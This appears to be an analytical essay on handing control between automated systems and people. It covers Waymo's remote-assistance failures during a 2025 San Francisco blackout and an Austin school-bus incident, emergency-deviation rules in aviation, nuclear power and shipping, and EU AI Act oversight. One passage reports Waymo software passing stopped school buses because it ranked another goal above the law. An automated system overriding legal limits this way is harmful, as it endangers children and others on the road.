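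Hollnagel and Dekker argue that machines themselves restrict improvisation because an automatic system is a finite automaton, with a fixed set of inputs, outputs and internal states, and rules for moving between states. A person can control it only through inputs in that set. If the system receives any other input, it may ignore it or go to a default state. If it misinterprets the input, it may enter a state that nobody anticipated.

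After a handover, people can do only what the remaining controls allow. The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 could stop the false stall protection because they were able to switch off individual air data units. If the stick had been their only control, diagnosing the fault would have been of little use. An experiment on improvisation therefore needs controls whose effects participants can combine in ways the task does not prescribe.

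Hollnagel and Dekker also criticise designers for imagining a worker who is compliant most of the time and creative when necessary. Designers rarely provide for that creativity. Most laboratory studies also neglect it, because they measure how well people resume a task they already know.

Roth and colleagues' simulated nuclear emergencies came closer to the question, because crews could skip steps that no longer suited the plant, and were sometimes right to do so and sometimes wrong. A laboratory version could give participants a procedure that works in most runs but causes harm in a few, without telling them which runs those are. Researchers could then vary the level of automation and the time available, and count how often participants depart from the procedure when they should and when they should not.

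## Waymo robotaxis that ask people for help

In most laboratory studies of handovers, a whole task passes between person and machine. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, hands over much less. When a car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a person and wait for the answer. The person, who may be in another country, does not steer or brake the car.

Two events in the winter of 2025–26 show how asking people for help can go wrong. In San Francisco, a power cut caused so many cars to send questions that staff could not keep up. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a person gave the wrong answer.

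### How remote assistance works

The engineering body SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of the Austin incident, uses this definition. In Waymo's cars, the process works roughly like this:

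1. The software meets something it cannot settle with enough confidence, such as a traffic light without power.
2. The car slows or stops. At a dark traffic light, it may wait until somebody replies.
3. The car sends a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff.
4. An agent judges the situation from a distance and answers.
5. The software takes the answer into account, and the car drives on by itself.

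This reversion is partial because the machine hands over one judgement and keeps the rest of the job. In Austin, the car asked the agent about what its sensors were detecting, so the agent took over part of the analysis. At a dark traffic light, the agent confirms that it is safe and appropriate to go. That resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if a person approves.

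Handing over so little avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. The agent doesn't need a feel for the controls, and a stationary car gives the agent time to think. But an agent who can only answer the car's question has little room to improvise and can't easily point out that it is the wrong question.

The car may also reject the advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the possibility that the cars in San Francisco had rejected everything the agents recommended. He was speculating before Waymo explained the event, and Waymo later gave a different cause. Designers of any such system still have to decide whether the person or the software prevails when they disagree.

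### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The utility, PG&E, told Smart Cities Dive that the main outage began at 13:09 and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days later, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes asked for confirmation first, a precaution Waymo had added when its service was new and much smaller.

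The cars therefore had a suitable rule but sometimes waited for permission to use it. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two regulators of driverless taxis, Waymo (2026) gives approximate times for what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours |
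| 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The suspension came almost an hour after the surge in requests. A Waymo manager later explained that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, PG&E's forecasts of when the power would return had also been too optimistic.

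### Counting the stops

Waymo robotaxis made more than 1,500 stops during the blackout, but some reports wrongly give this figure as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled cars.

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 23:00, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. At a hearing city supervisors held on the blackout on 2 March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood also gave the figure of 1,593 and correctly called it a number of stoppages. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area. The company's whole San Francisco fleet was about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows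 the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Even the correct figure is hard to interpret. The CPUC counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary without reviewing each stop by hand. Some of the 1,593 stops also had other causes, including heavy traffic and erratic drivers. So nobody outside the company can say how many cars were waiting for an answer at a dark signal. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because a car that waited at a junction may have crossed it later and been counted in both totals.

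At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but it claimed that its data on stops was confidential. It voluntarily released the total three weeks later.

In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 cars according to SFCTA. Waymo gave KQED a slightly different count, saying that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that firefighters or other emergency workers had moved two. Some of the retrieved cars were already parked out of the way of traffic.

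### Emergency services on hold

A stopped car is usually harmless to its passengers but can endanger people elsewhere. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews during the blackout. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo has a hotline for such cases. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that her staff had called it 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. The fire department's deputy chief of operations said that crews can ask Waymo to move a stalled car remotely. Sometimes they cannot get through or the remote staff cannot move the car.

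The mayor then contacted Waymo's executives himself and got through almost immediately, and emergency workers moved cars by hand. Both improvisations worked, but getting through to Waymo depended on who was calling, and moving the cars took workers away from emergencies. Carroll called it untenable for her colleagues to serve as roadside assistance for Waymo.

At the same hearing, Waymo said that, by its own comparison, its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. Even if the figure is accurate, a crash rate does not include harm from a delayed ambulance, so it cannot show whether the cars made the city safer that evening.

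### Why one shared cause overwhelms a help desk

A help desk that works well every day can fail within minutes. Suppose 800 cars share five agents, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer each question. Together, the five can answer 600 questions an hour.

| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from each moving car per hour | 0.5 | 3 |
| Questions per hour if all 800 cars are moving | 400 | 2,400 |
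| Answers the agents can give per hour | 600 | 600 |

On an ordinary evening, the cars' requests for help are independent of one another, so they tend to be spread out. One car comes up behind a badly parked van, and half an hour later another meets a hand-painted road sign. The number of requests in an hour averages 400 and typically varies by about √400 = 20, so even 460 would be rare and 600 would practically never happen. With five agents, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at about six seconds. A manager might reasonably conclude from these figures that five agents are plenty.

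In the blackout, every car has the same reason to request help at the same time. Requests arrive four times as fast as the agents can answer them, so the queue at first grows by 30 cars a minute. Growth then slows because waiting cars don't reach other junctions and send no new requests. After ten minutes, about 240 cars are waiting.

The queue stops growing when the moving cars send exactly as many questions as the agents can answer:

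200 moving cars × 3 questions an hour = 600 questions an hour

The other 600 cars are stationary. The agents are working as fast as ever, but at 600 answers an hour, each car waits an hour for its turn. Hiring a sixth agent would cut the wait only to about 47 minutes. To keep up with all 800 cars, the company would need at least 20 agents, 15 of whom would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary evening.

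Real streets can be worse than this because stationary cars can block each other, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in pictures of the blackout. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer. Smith suspected that companies had inadequate systems for sorting such requests, and that treating each car as independent made these jams harder to clear.

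But a shared cause also means that many of the questions have the same answer. If Waymo can tell every car at once that the area has lost power, and each car then sends fewer than 0.75 questions an hour, the original five agents can cope.

It is unclear how many people Waymo had on duty that evening. At the hearing, the company gave a figure of about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. KQED puts its national fleet at about 3,000 cars, which would mean one assistant for every 43 cars, but SFCTA records that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants accordingly, but this did not prevent the backlog on 20 December.

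### A wrong answer in Austin

The Austin incident took place at about 7:55 on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, with no known shortage of staff. A school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

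The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent misunderstood the scene. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have seen other traffic moving and drawn the wrong conclusion. The automation had worked well up to this point. It had stopped the car, detected its own uncertainty and put the car in a state that could safely last for minutes, so the agent did not face the time pressure of a falling aircraft or a boiling reactor.

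Asking the question made the outcome worse, because the car would have obeyed the law if it had waited until the bus folded in its stop arms. Presumably Waymo's cars ask such questions so that they do not wait indefinitely behind parked buses. But a wrong "no" may send a car towards a child crossing the road, which is far worse than the delay caused by a wrong "yes". A designer could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car moves past a bus, though this would mean more work for the help desk.

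### Mistaken and deliberate departures from the law

The car broke a traffic law, but this was an error rather than a deliberate violation. The agent answered a factual question incorrectly, and the software acted on that answer. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anybody decided to break the law.

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo traces the problem to an August 2025 software release. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and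 drove on.

This looks more like a deliberate departure, since the software ranked another goal above the rule about buses. But no person chose that ranking for this situation. Waymo changed it after discovering the effect, and by 17 November 2025 all 3,067 affected cars had new software that gave priority to staying stopped for the bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

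An agent could also depart from procedure deliberately. Suppose the agent sees that a bus has its signals on, but also that the Waymo car is blocking an ambulance and no children are near. Sending the car forward might then be a safe violation. If the car asks only whether the signals are on and accepts only a yes or no, the agent would have to give a false answer to move it. The record would show a mistake about the bus, and the company would learn nothing about the conflict between stopping for the bus and clearing the way for the ambulance.

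### Letting the cars decide more on their own

Waymo responded to the blackout by reducing how often its cars ask for help. It set up an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the context they lacked. Jain told the supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say by how much.

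The main remedy therefore raises the level of automation in an emergency, whereas reversion is supposed to lower it to bring in human judgement. There is a good case for the remedy here, because the right behaviour at a dark signal is well known and Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 signals without incident. If agents almost always told the cars to go, their approval added delay and little safety, and most of the requests were false alarms in which the car handed over a decision it would have got right.

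The best evidence on this point would be how often the agents refused permission, but Waymo's filing leaves that out. The company also does not say how many of the 7,000 crossings an agent approved, so readers cannot tell from the total how well the cars would have done alone.

During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some dark junctions, so the usual four-way stop rule did not apply there. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software because of a problem with officers' signals. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one of its cars had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Although the recall did not arise from the blackout, it shows that a car that crosses dark junctions without asking for help has to recognise when the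 usual rule no longer applies.

A mistake in marking a whole region affects every car that receives the instruction, while an agent's wrong answer affects only one. Waymo could limit the damage by having each car keep acting on its own checks for pedestrians, crossing traffic and police officers regardless of the regional instruction, and by letting it send a question when those checks conflict with the instruction.

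### Backup staff and proof of readiness

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, sees the blackout as a mild warning. He told reporters that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand some proof that robotaxi companies can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to the Cyprus Mail.

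The queue example supports one of their points, that a company's record on ordinary days reveals little about its capacity in a disaster, so a regulator has to assess that capacity separately. But fleet size is only a rough guide, because a large fleet whose cars rarely need help may put less strain on its agents than a small one whose cars request help at every dark junction. A regulator could instead require each company to simulate a citywide blackout and report how many questions its cars would send, how long they would wait and where they would stop.

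Backup staff also need a working connection to the cars. Axios reported that the San Francisco outage disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention a loss of contact in its filing. But an earthquake could cut off the cars when they most needed advice, however many agents were available. This is a strong argument for Waymo's decision to make the cars less dependent on people, though the company would still need people to retrieve stopped cars.

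Smith considers the blackout unusual but foreseeable. He and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covered lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by driverless cars. He also points to a federal advisory committee that recommended planning for such scenarios in late 2024. The US government has since disbanded the committee. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals and smaller outages, but had not prepared its remote assistance team for so many dark signals at once.

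### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's levels of driving automation are separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten. At SAE level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the car must manage its own failures within a limited area or set of conditions. If it cannot continue its trip, it must bring itself to a safe, stable stop, which SAE calls the minimal risk condition. Waymo classes its cars as level 4.

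Smith has argued for four years that the concept needs a minimum standard for how safe the stopped state must be. Without one, a company might claim the same status for a car stopped at the kerb and a car stopped in the middle of a junction.

He also proposes classifying cars by what they do while they wait for remote assistance. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition belongs at level 4. If it pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably more accurate. Smith first wrote this before the blackout, when he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited. Waymo has since confirmed in its filing that some of them stayed at the junctions.

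If a car needs an answer from a person before it will clear the road, that person is part of what makes it safe, and a regulator has good reason to ask how quickly the answer will come. Waymo might describe the wait as caution within a normal trip rather than a failure, since these cars were able to drive and most eventually did, but a stationary car obstructs an ambulance either way.

A workable minimum standard would have to account for where cars stop and how many stop together. A two-minute stop may be acceptable on a quiet side street and unacceptable outside a fire station. A stop that is safe for one car can close a road when ten cars make it together, so assessing each vehicle separately would not be enough.

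### What regulators had done by November 2026

San Francisco's supervisors could question Waymo but not regulate it, because the state holds most of that power. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the committee heard the matter and filed it.

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, addresses the 53-minute wait. It required operators of driverless cars to have a telephone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency workers could reach a person within 30 seconds. It also provides for instructions that tell driverless cars to keep out of an emergency area. The 30-second limit would not by itself shorten the queue of questions from the cars, but a crew that gets through quickly can ask for a particular car to be moved.

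The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said after the blackout that it was preparing rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety and responsiveness. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. It also opposed a fixed response time for its passenger support staff, arguing that staffing needs would change as the fleet grew and the cars needed less human help.

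The school-bus cases went to federal investigators. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an official at the road-safety regulator asked Waymo whether it would keep its cars off the roads while pupils were travelling to and from school, as Austin's school district had requested after 19 documented incidents. Waymo refused to suspend its service in school districts because it believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

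On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished updating the cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query involves 2,895 cars and quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but citations depend on somebody seeing and reporting each incident. The NTSB is investigating the Austin cases separately and intends to recommend ways to prevent more of them. Its March 2026 account did not determine the probable cause.

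Later in November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November, it filed two recalls, one for cars that might enter closed freeway lanes and the other for the problem with officers' signals. It had finished the update for officers' signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

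The software changes in these recalls may not be enough to fix the school-bus cases. The Austin incident happened eight weeks after Waymo completed the school-bus update, and a correct answer from the agent in Michigan would have kept the car where it was. If NHTSA finds other wrong answers from agents in the later incidents, Waymo will also have to change how its agents see a scene, how they are trained and how much a single reply can make a car do.

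## Rules that permit departures from procedure in an emergency

A remote agent who can only answer queries from a car cannot openly break a traffic rule, even for a good reason. The law does allow pilots, reactor operators and ships' officers to depart from rules in an emergency when following them would be dangerous. The laws in the three fields differ in who decides, which rules they may set aside and whether the departure must be reported.

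Permitting departures in an emergency carries a risk, because people who have departed from a rule once without harm may do it again with less reason. A regulator that never hears about these departures cannot correct the people or the rule.

### Pilots

In US aviation, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (section 91.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations) makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in part 91 to the extent required to meet the emergency. The pilot does not need approval and has to send a written report only if the head of the FAA requests one.

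"This part" is Part 91, which contains the general flight rules, such as those on speed, height and obeying air traffic control. It does not include an airline's manual. A separate rule for scheduled airlines, section 121.557, lets the captain depart from prescribed operating procedures as well, and requires a report within ten days of the captain's return to base.

A pilot may deviate from the rules only as far as the emergency requires. A fire on board may justify descending without clearance, but not breaking a rule that has nothing to do with getting the aircraft down.

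### Nuclear operators

US nuclear plants have a stricter rule, in section 50.54(x) and (y) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In an emergency, the company that holds the licence may take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or a technical specification, which is an operating limit contained in the licence. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no "immediately apparent" action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection. A licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve the departure beforehand.

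Before the tsunami, the operators at Fukushima Daiichi kept to the cooling limit in their technical specifications. A US crew in their position could not have used paragraph (x) to cool the reactor faster, because they could protect it adequately within the limit. After the power failed, they could have used the paragraph if faster cooling had been the only protection they could see. A crew doesn't have to prove that no lawful alternative existed, because the paragraph requires only that none was "apparent".

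The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the company to tell the NRC about a departure from the technical specifications within an hour, unless it has already reported the event as a declared emergency. While the event lasts, the company must also report how well its measures are working and anything about the plant's behaviour "that is not understood". This gives people outside the control room a chance to correct a crew's mental model, as the technicians did for Lufthansa flight 1829. Another section of the Code requires a formal report of these departures.

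The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), draft guidance on paragraph (y), treats the senior operator as the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior managers are available, they make the decision, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. An industry template had required both the emergency director and a senior operator to agree, and the draft allowed companies to keep that arrangement.

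Requiring a manager and the control room operators to agree slows the decision but keeps someone who knows the reactor in detail involved. At Fukushima Daiichi, the people who told Masao Yoshida to stop injecting seawater outranked him but knew less about the state of the plant. Under the NRC's reading of the rule, such a manager could refuse a departure that the operators wanted, or order one they thought unwise.

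The US has kept the permission for newer kinds of reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* repeats it in almost the same words for plants licensed under a newer set of rules, including "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose designs do not rely on operators to limit an accident. Keeping the permission is a sensible precaution in case the designers have not foreseen everything.

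### Ships' officers

Rule 2 of the international collision regulations, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, requires people who interpret and follow the regulations to take account of all dangers and of any special circumstances "which may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger." The rule does not specify who decides whether to depart, and it does not require approval or a report.

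The other half of Rule 2 can make departure a duty. Under it, nothing in the regulations excuses a ship, its owner, its master or its crew from the consequences of neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship or the circumstances require. An officer who holds course into a collision because the other ship should have given way may therefore be at fault for complying. The officer may also be at fault for departing from the regulations without need, so the law creates the double bind that Dekker describes.

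A court may have to decide whether a departure from procedure was permitted. *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* (Bozzi, 2024) discusses Rule 17, which covers a ship that has to keep its course and speed while another gives way. That ship may act contrary to its obligations only if this is a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision. The rule is strict because each officer steers according to what the other ship should do, so an unexpected turn can cause the collision it was supposed to prevent.

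| | US pilots | US nuclear plants | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may depart** | The pilot in command | The company that holds the licence | Rule 2 names no single person |
| **From what** | Any rule of Part 91 | A licence condition or technical specification | The collision regulations |
| **Trigger** | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | An emergency in which the action is immediately needed for public safety and no adequate lawful action is apparent | Special circumstances that make it necessary to avoid immediate danger |
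| **Approval** | None | At least a licensed senior operator, beforehand | None |
| **Report** | In writing, if the FAA requests it | To the NRC within an hour, and a formal event report | None under Rule 2 |

All three rules require urgency. A similar rule would not have covered the shortcut at Tokaimura or the low-speed check on XL Airways flight 888T, because the people involved could have stopped. None of the rules makes permission depend on a good result. The extra approval at nuclear plants is reasonable because reactor operators usually have more time than pilots, and several people are already in the control room.

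### Overriding a machine under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a law of 2024, gives people a different kind of freedom. It sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as safety components in the management of road traffic or the supply of electricity. Under Article 14, the provider must design and supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

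- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

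The right to override covers the machine's output but not the organisation's rules. For example, a grid operator may disregard an AI system's advice to keep a power line in service, but Article 14 does not remove a company requirement for a second signature before anyone disconnects the line. Article 26 expressly leaves the organisation's other legal obligations in place. To skip the second signature in an emergency, the operator needs a separate permission, like the one in section 50.54(x).

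The emergency rules permit a departure from procedure but don't ensure that anyone can carry it out. At the Swedish nuclear plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited, legal permission to open the isolation valves would not have helped while the automatic lock held them shut. People need a control that works, the authority to use it, and an understanding of the machine. The first 737 MAX crews had cut-out switches but lacked that understanding, because they had never heard of MCAS.

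Article 14's warning about over-reliance is probably its weakest part. A provider could nominally comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, and people who know about automation bias can still trust a system too much after it has been right for months. Short periods of manual control, like those that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested, seem more promising than a warning.

These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including those for traffic and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Article 14 will not apply to them directly.

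### Fallback states for autonomous ships

An international code for ships now covers reversion more directly. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It applies to cargo ships with functions that run autonomously or under remote control, even with a crew on board. IMO (2026) announced that the code would take effect on 1 July 2026 and remain voluntary for at least two years. A mandatory version should be in force on 1 January 2032, according to Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report*.

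The code distinguishes the limits of each system from those of the whole ship. An automatic lookout system, for example, might be designed for a minimum visibility, and should be able to detect whether conditions are still within its limits. If fog reduces visibility below that minimum but the ship can continue safely with radar and a remote operator, the ship is only in a "degraded state". If the ship as a whole can no longer stay within its limits, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers defined in advance.

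Designers must also define how the ship enters the fallback state and recovers from it, and this response must be testable. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. Designers should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as those that disabled two vanes on the Airbus flights and overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

These rules are sound for a planned reversion, but they can't guarantee a safe response to an event nobody has imagined. The code links fallback states to failures and conditions "identified at the design stage". It has a separate term, "unsafe state", for a ship that is outside its limits and has not reached a fallback state. An unforeseen failure could leave a ship in an unsafe state, and its safety would then depend on people who can intervene. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code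 for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that crew on board and ashore should be able to understand the system's output, verify its decisions and override it.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between such oversight and the idea of an autonomous ship. Her analysis is based on a draft of the code with a similar definition. The contradiction is smaller if "autonomous" describes single functions under specified conditions, as it does in the adopted text. A computer can choose a ship's course without an officer's approval while the officer can still veto it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

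Following Rule 2 would be harder for such a ship. The code gives autonomous ships no privilege over others, so software that always obeyed the steering rules would fail in the rare case where safety requires a departure. Programmers can include the departures they foresee, but for the others the ship needs an officer who notices in time that a departure is necessary.

### How an exception becomes normal

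The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of such drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the US space shuttle that broke up soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found damage to a ring after a flight in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They studied the damage and concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin, and the shuttle kept returning safely. The engineers came to expect some damage and then judged worse damage against this new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

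Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's rules, which included formal procedures for accepting a known risk, but that their idea of an acceptable risk had gradually changed. People often use her term, "normalization of deviance", for habitual rule-breaking instead. At Tokaimura, by contrast, the workers and then the company departed from the licence without asking the regulator. Vaughan's case is more worrying for anyone who hopes paperwork will prevent such a change, because the engineers had reported the damage and discussed it repeatedly.

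*Bending The Rules*, by the psychologist Patrick Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, distinguishes exceptional violations, which happen in rare circumstances such as an emergency, from routine ones, which a work group accepts as the normal way to do the job. One of its examples of an exceptional violation is a worker who enters a tank, against the rules, to help a colleague overcome by fumes. Routine violations can become so automatic that people no longer feel they are breaking a rule.

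They tested what leads to violations on 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea oil and gas installations. Four factors explained 64 per cent of the variation in how much people reported breaking rules:

- they expected to have to bend the rules to get the work done
- they felt able to do the job without following the procedures closely
- they saw opportunities for shortcuts or better methods
- their work was poorly planned, so they had to solve problems as they arose

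Good intentions did not predict compliance. The confidence that helps an expert improvise in an emergency may also lead the same expert to skip steps on an ordinary day, which is a drawback of relying on skilled people to rescue a system. In related offshore research, about a third of respondents had not broken rules recently but would have found it easy to, so a clean record doesn't show that a workforce is committed to its procedures.

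These results are self-reported and concern everyday work, so they do not establish that a legal permission for emergencies leads to routine violations. All three emergency rules require urgency, which should make routine violations less likely as long as somebody checks whether the emergencies were real. The NRC learns of each departure from technical specifications within an hour and could notice if one plant used the permission often. The FAA may not learn of a departure under section 91.3 unless it already has a reason to ask.

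### What observers saw in airline cockpits

*Meeting Expectations* (Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues, 2008) reports observations of crews at US commercial airlines by the psychologist Robert Helmreich and his colleagues, who counted intentional non-compliance as a type of error.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type that mattered | Number that mattered per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
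| Intentional non-compliance | 54% | 2% | About 1 |
| Procedural error | 29% | 23% | About 7 |

Crews broke rules on purpose more often than they made any other kind of error, but procedural errors were several times more likely to affect the safety of the flight. Errors of flying skill were the most dangerous, especially close to the ground.

The low figure of 2 per cent is not entirely reassuring, since it also helps to explain drift. If each violation independently has a 2 per cent chance of a noticeable consequence, a pilot who commits ten has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none:

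0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

After 50, the chance of having seen none is still 36 per cent. Most of these pilots conclude from experience that the rule is unnecessary, although the risk has not changed.

By contrast, a Boeing study cited in the same paper found that pilots could have prevented well over half of the major airline accidents between 1982 and 1991 by following procedures. Both findings can be true, because a very common behaviour will appear in many accidents even if it rarely causes harm. Dekker's objection applies to the Boeing figure, which leaves out the flights on which pilots broke the same procedures and landed safely.

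Hudson and his colleagues agree with Reason that the main danger is an error made during a violation. *Bending The Rules* supports this with a survey of 1,656 drivers. Those who reported more violations had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and exposure to traffic, but reported errors and lapses did not predict accidents. The survey does not establish that the violations came before the errors that caused the accidents, and drivers may not notice or remember their errors.

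The cockpit percentages also do not show how many flights or crews they represent, or whether crews that broke one rule went on to make more errors than other crews. Pilots may follow more rules than usual when they know they are being watched. The most important limit is that the percentages come from ordinary flights, so they cannot show how often departing from procedure in an emergency helps or harms.

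### Reporting, judging and repairing

Organisations that want people to report departures from procedure must not punish them for reasonable ones. Safety specialists say an organisation has a just culture if it follows this rule but still punishes sabotage and recklessness. *Meeting Expectations* describes a widely used chart for deciding whether to punish someone. The manager asks whether the person meant harm, whether the procedure was clear and workable, whether someone with the same experience would probably have done the same, and whether the person has a history of violations.

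The substitution test compares what an operator did with what someone else would have done in the same situation, which directs attention to what the operator knew at the time. It is hard to apply after an unusual emergency because few colleagues have faced anything similar. An organisation could put other crews through the same situation in a simulator, or describe it to experienced colleagues without revealing how it ended, since people more readily call a departure from procedure reckless when they know it failed.

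A just-culture policy can also fail. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery introduced one after a safety review in 2004, announced a "culture of discipline" and increased punishment. An explosion there killed 15 workers in March 2005, but the policy was too new for this to be a fair test. Hudson and his colleagues found other problems with the chart. It began with the worst offences and gave a lot of space to penalties, and workers at one offshore site called it "Seven ways to get yourself sacked". Managers were required to fix problems only after a worker's violation had exposed them, although supervisors often knew about violations and tolerated them to get the job done.

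The paper's proposed replacement sets consequences for line managers as well as workers, and covers exemplary behaviour. This is fairer, and useful for emergencies because a crew that departed from procedure for good reasons deserves more than to go unpunished. Finding out whether it makes people report more would require data from before and after its introduction.

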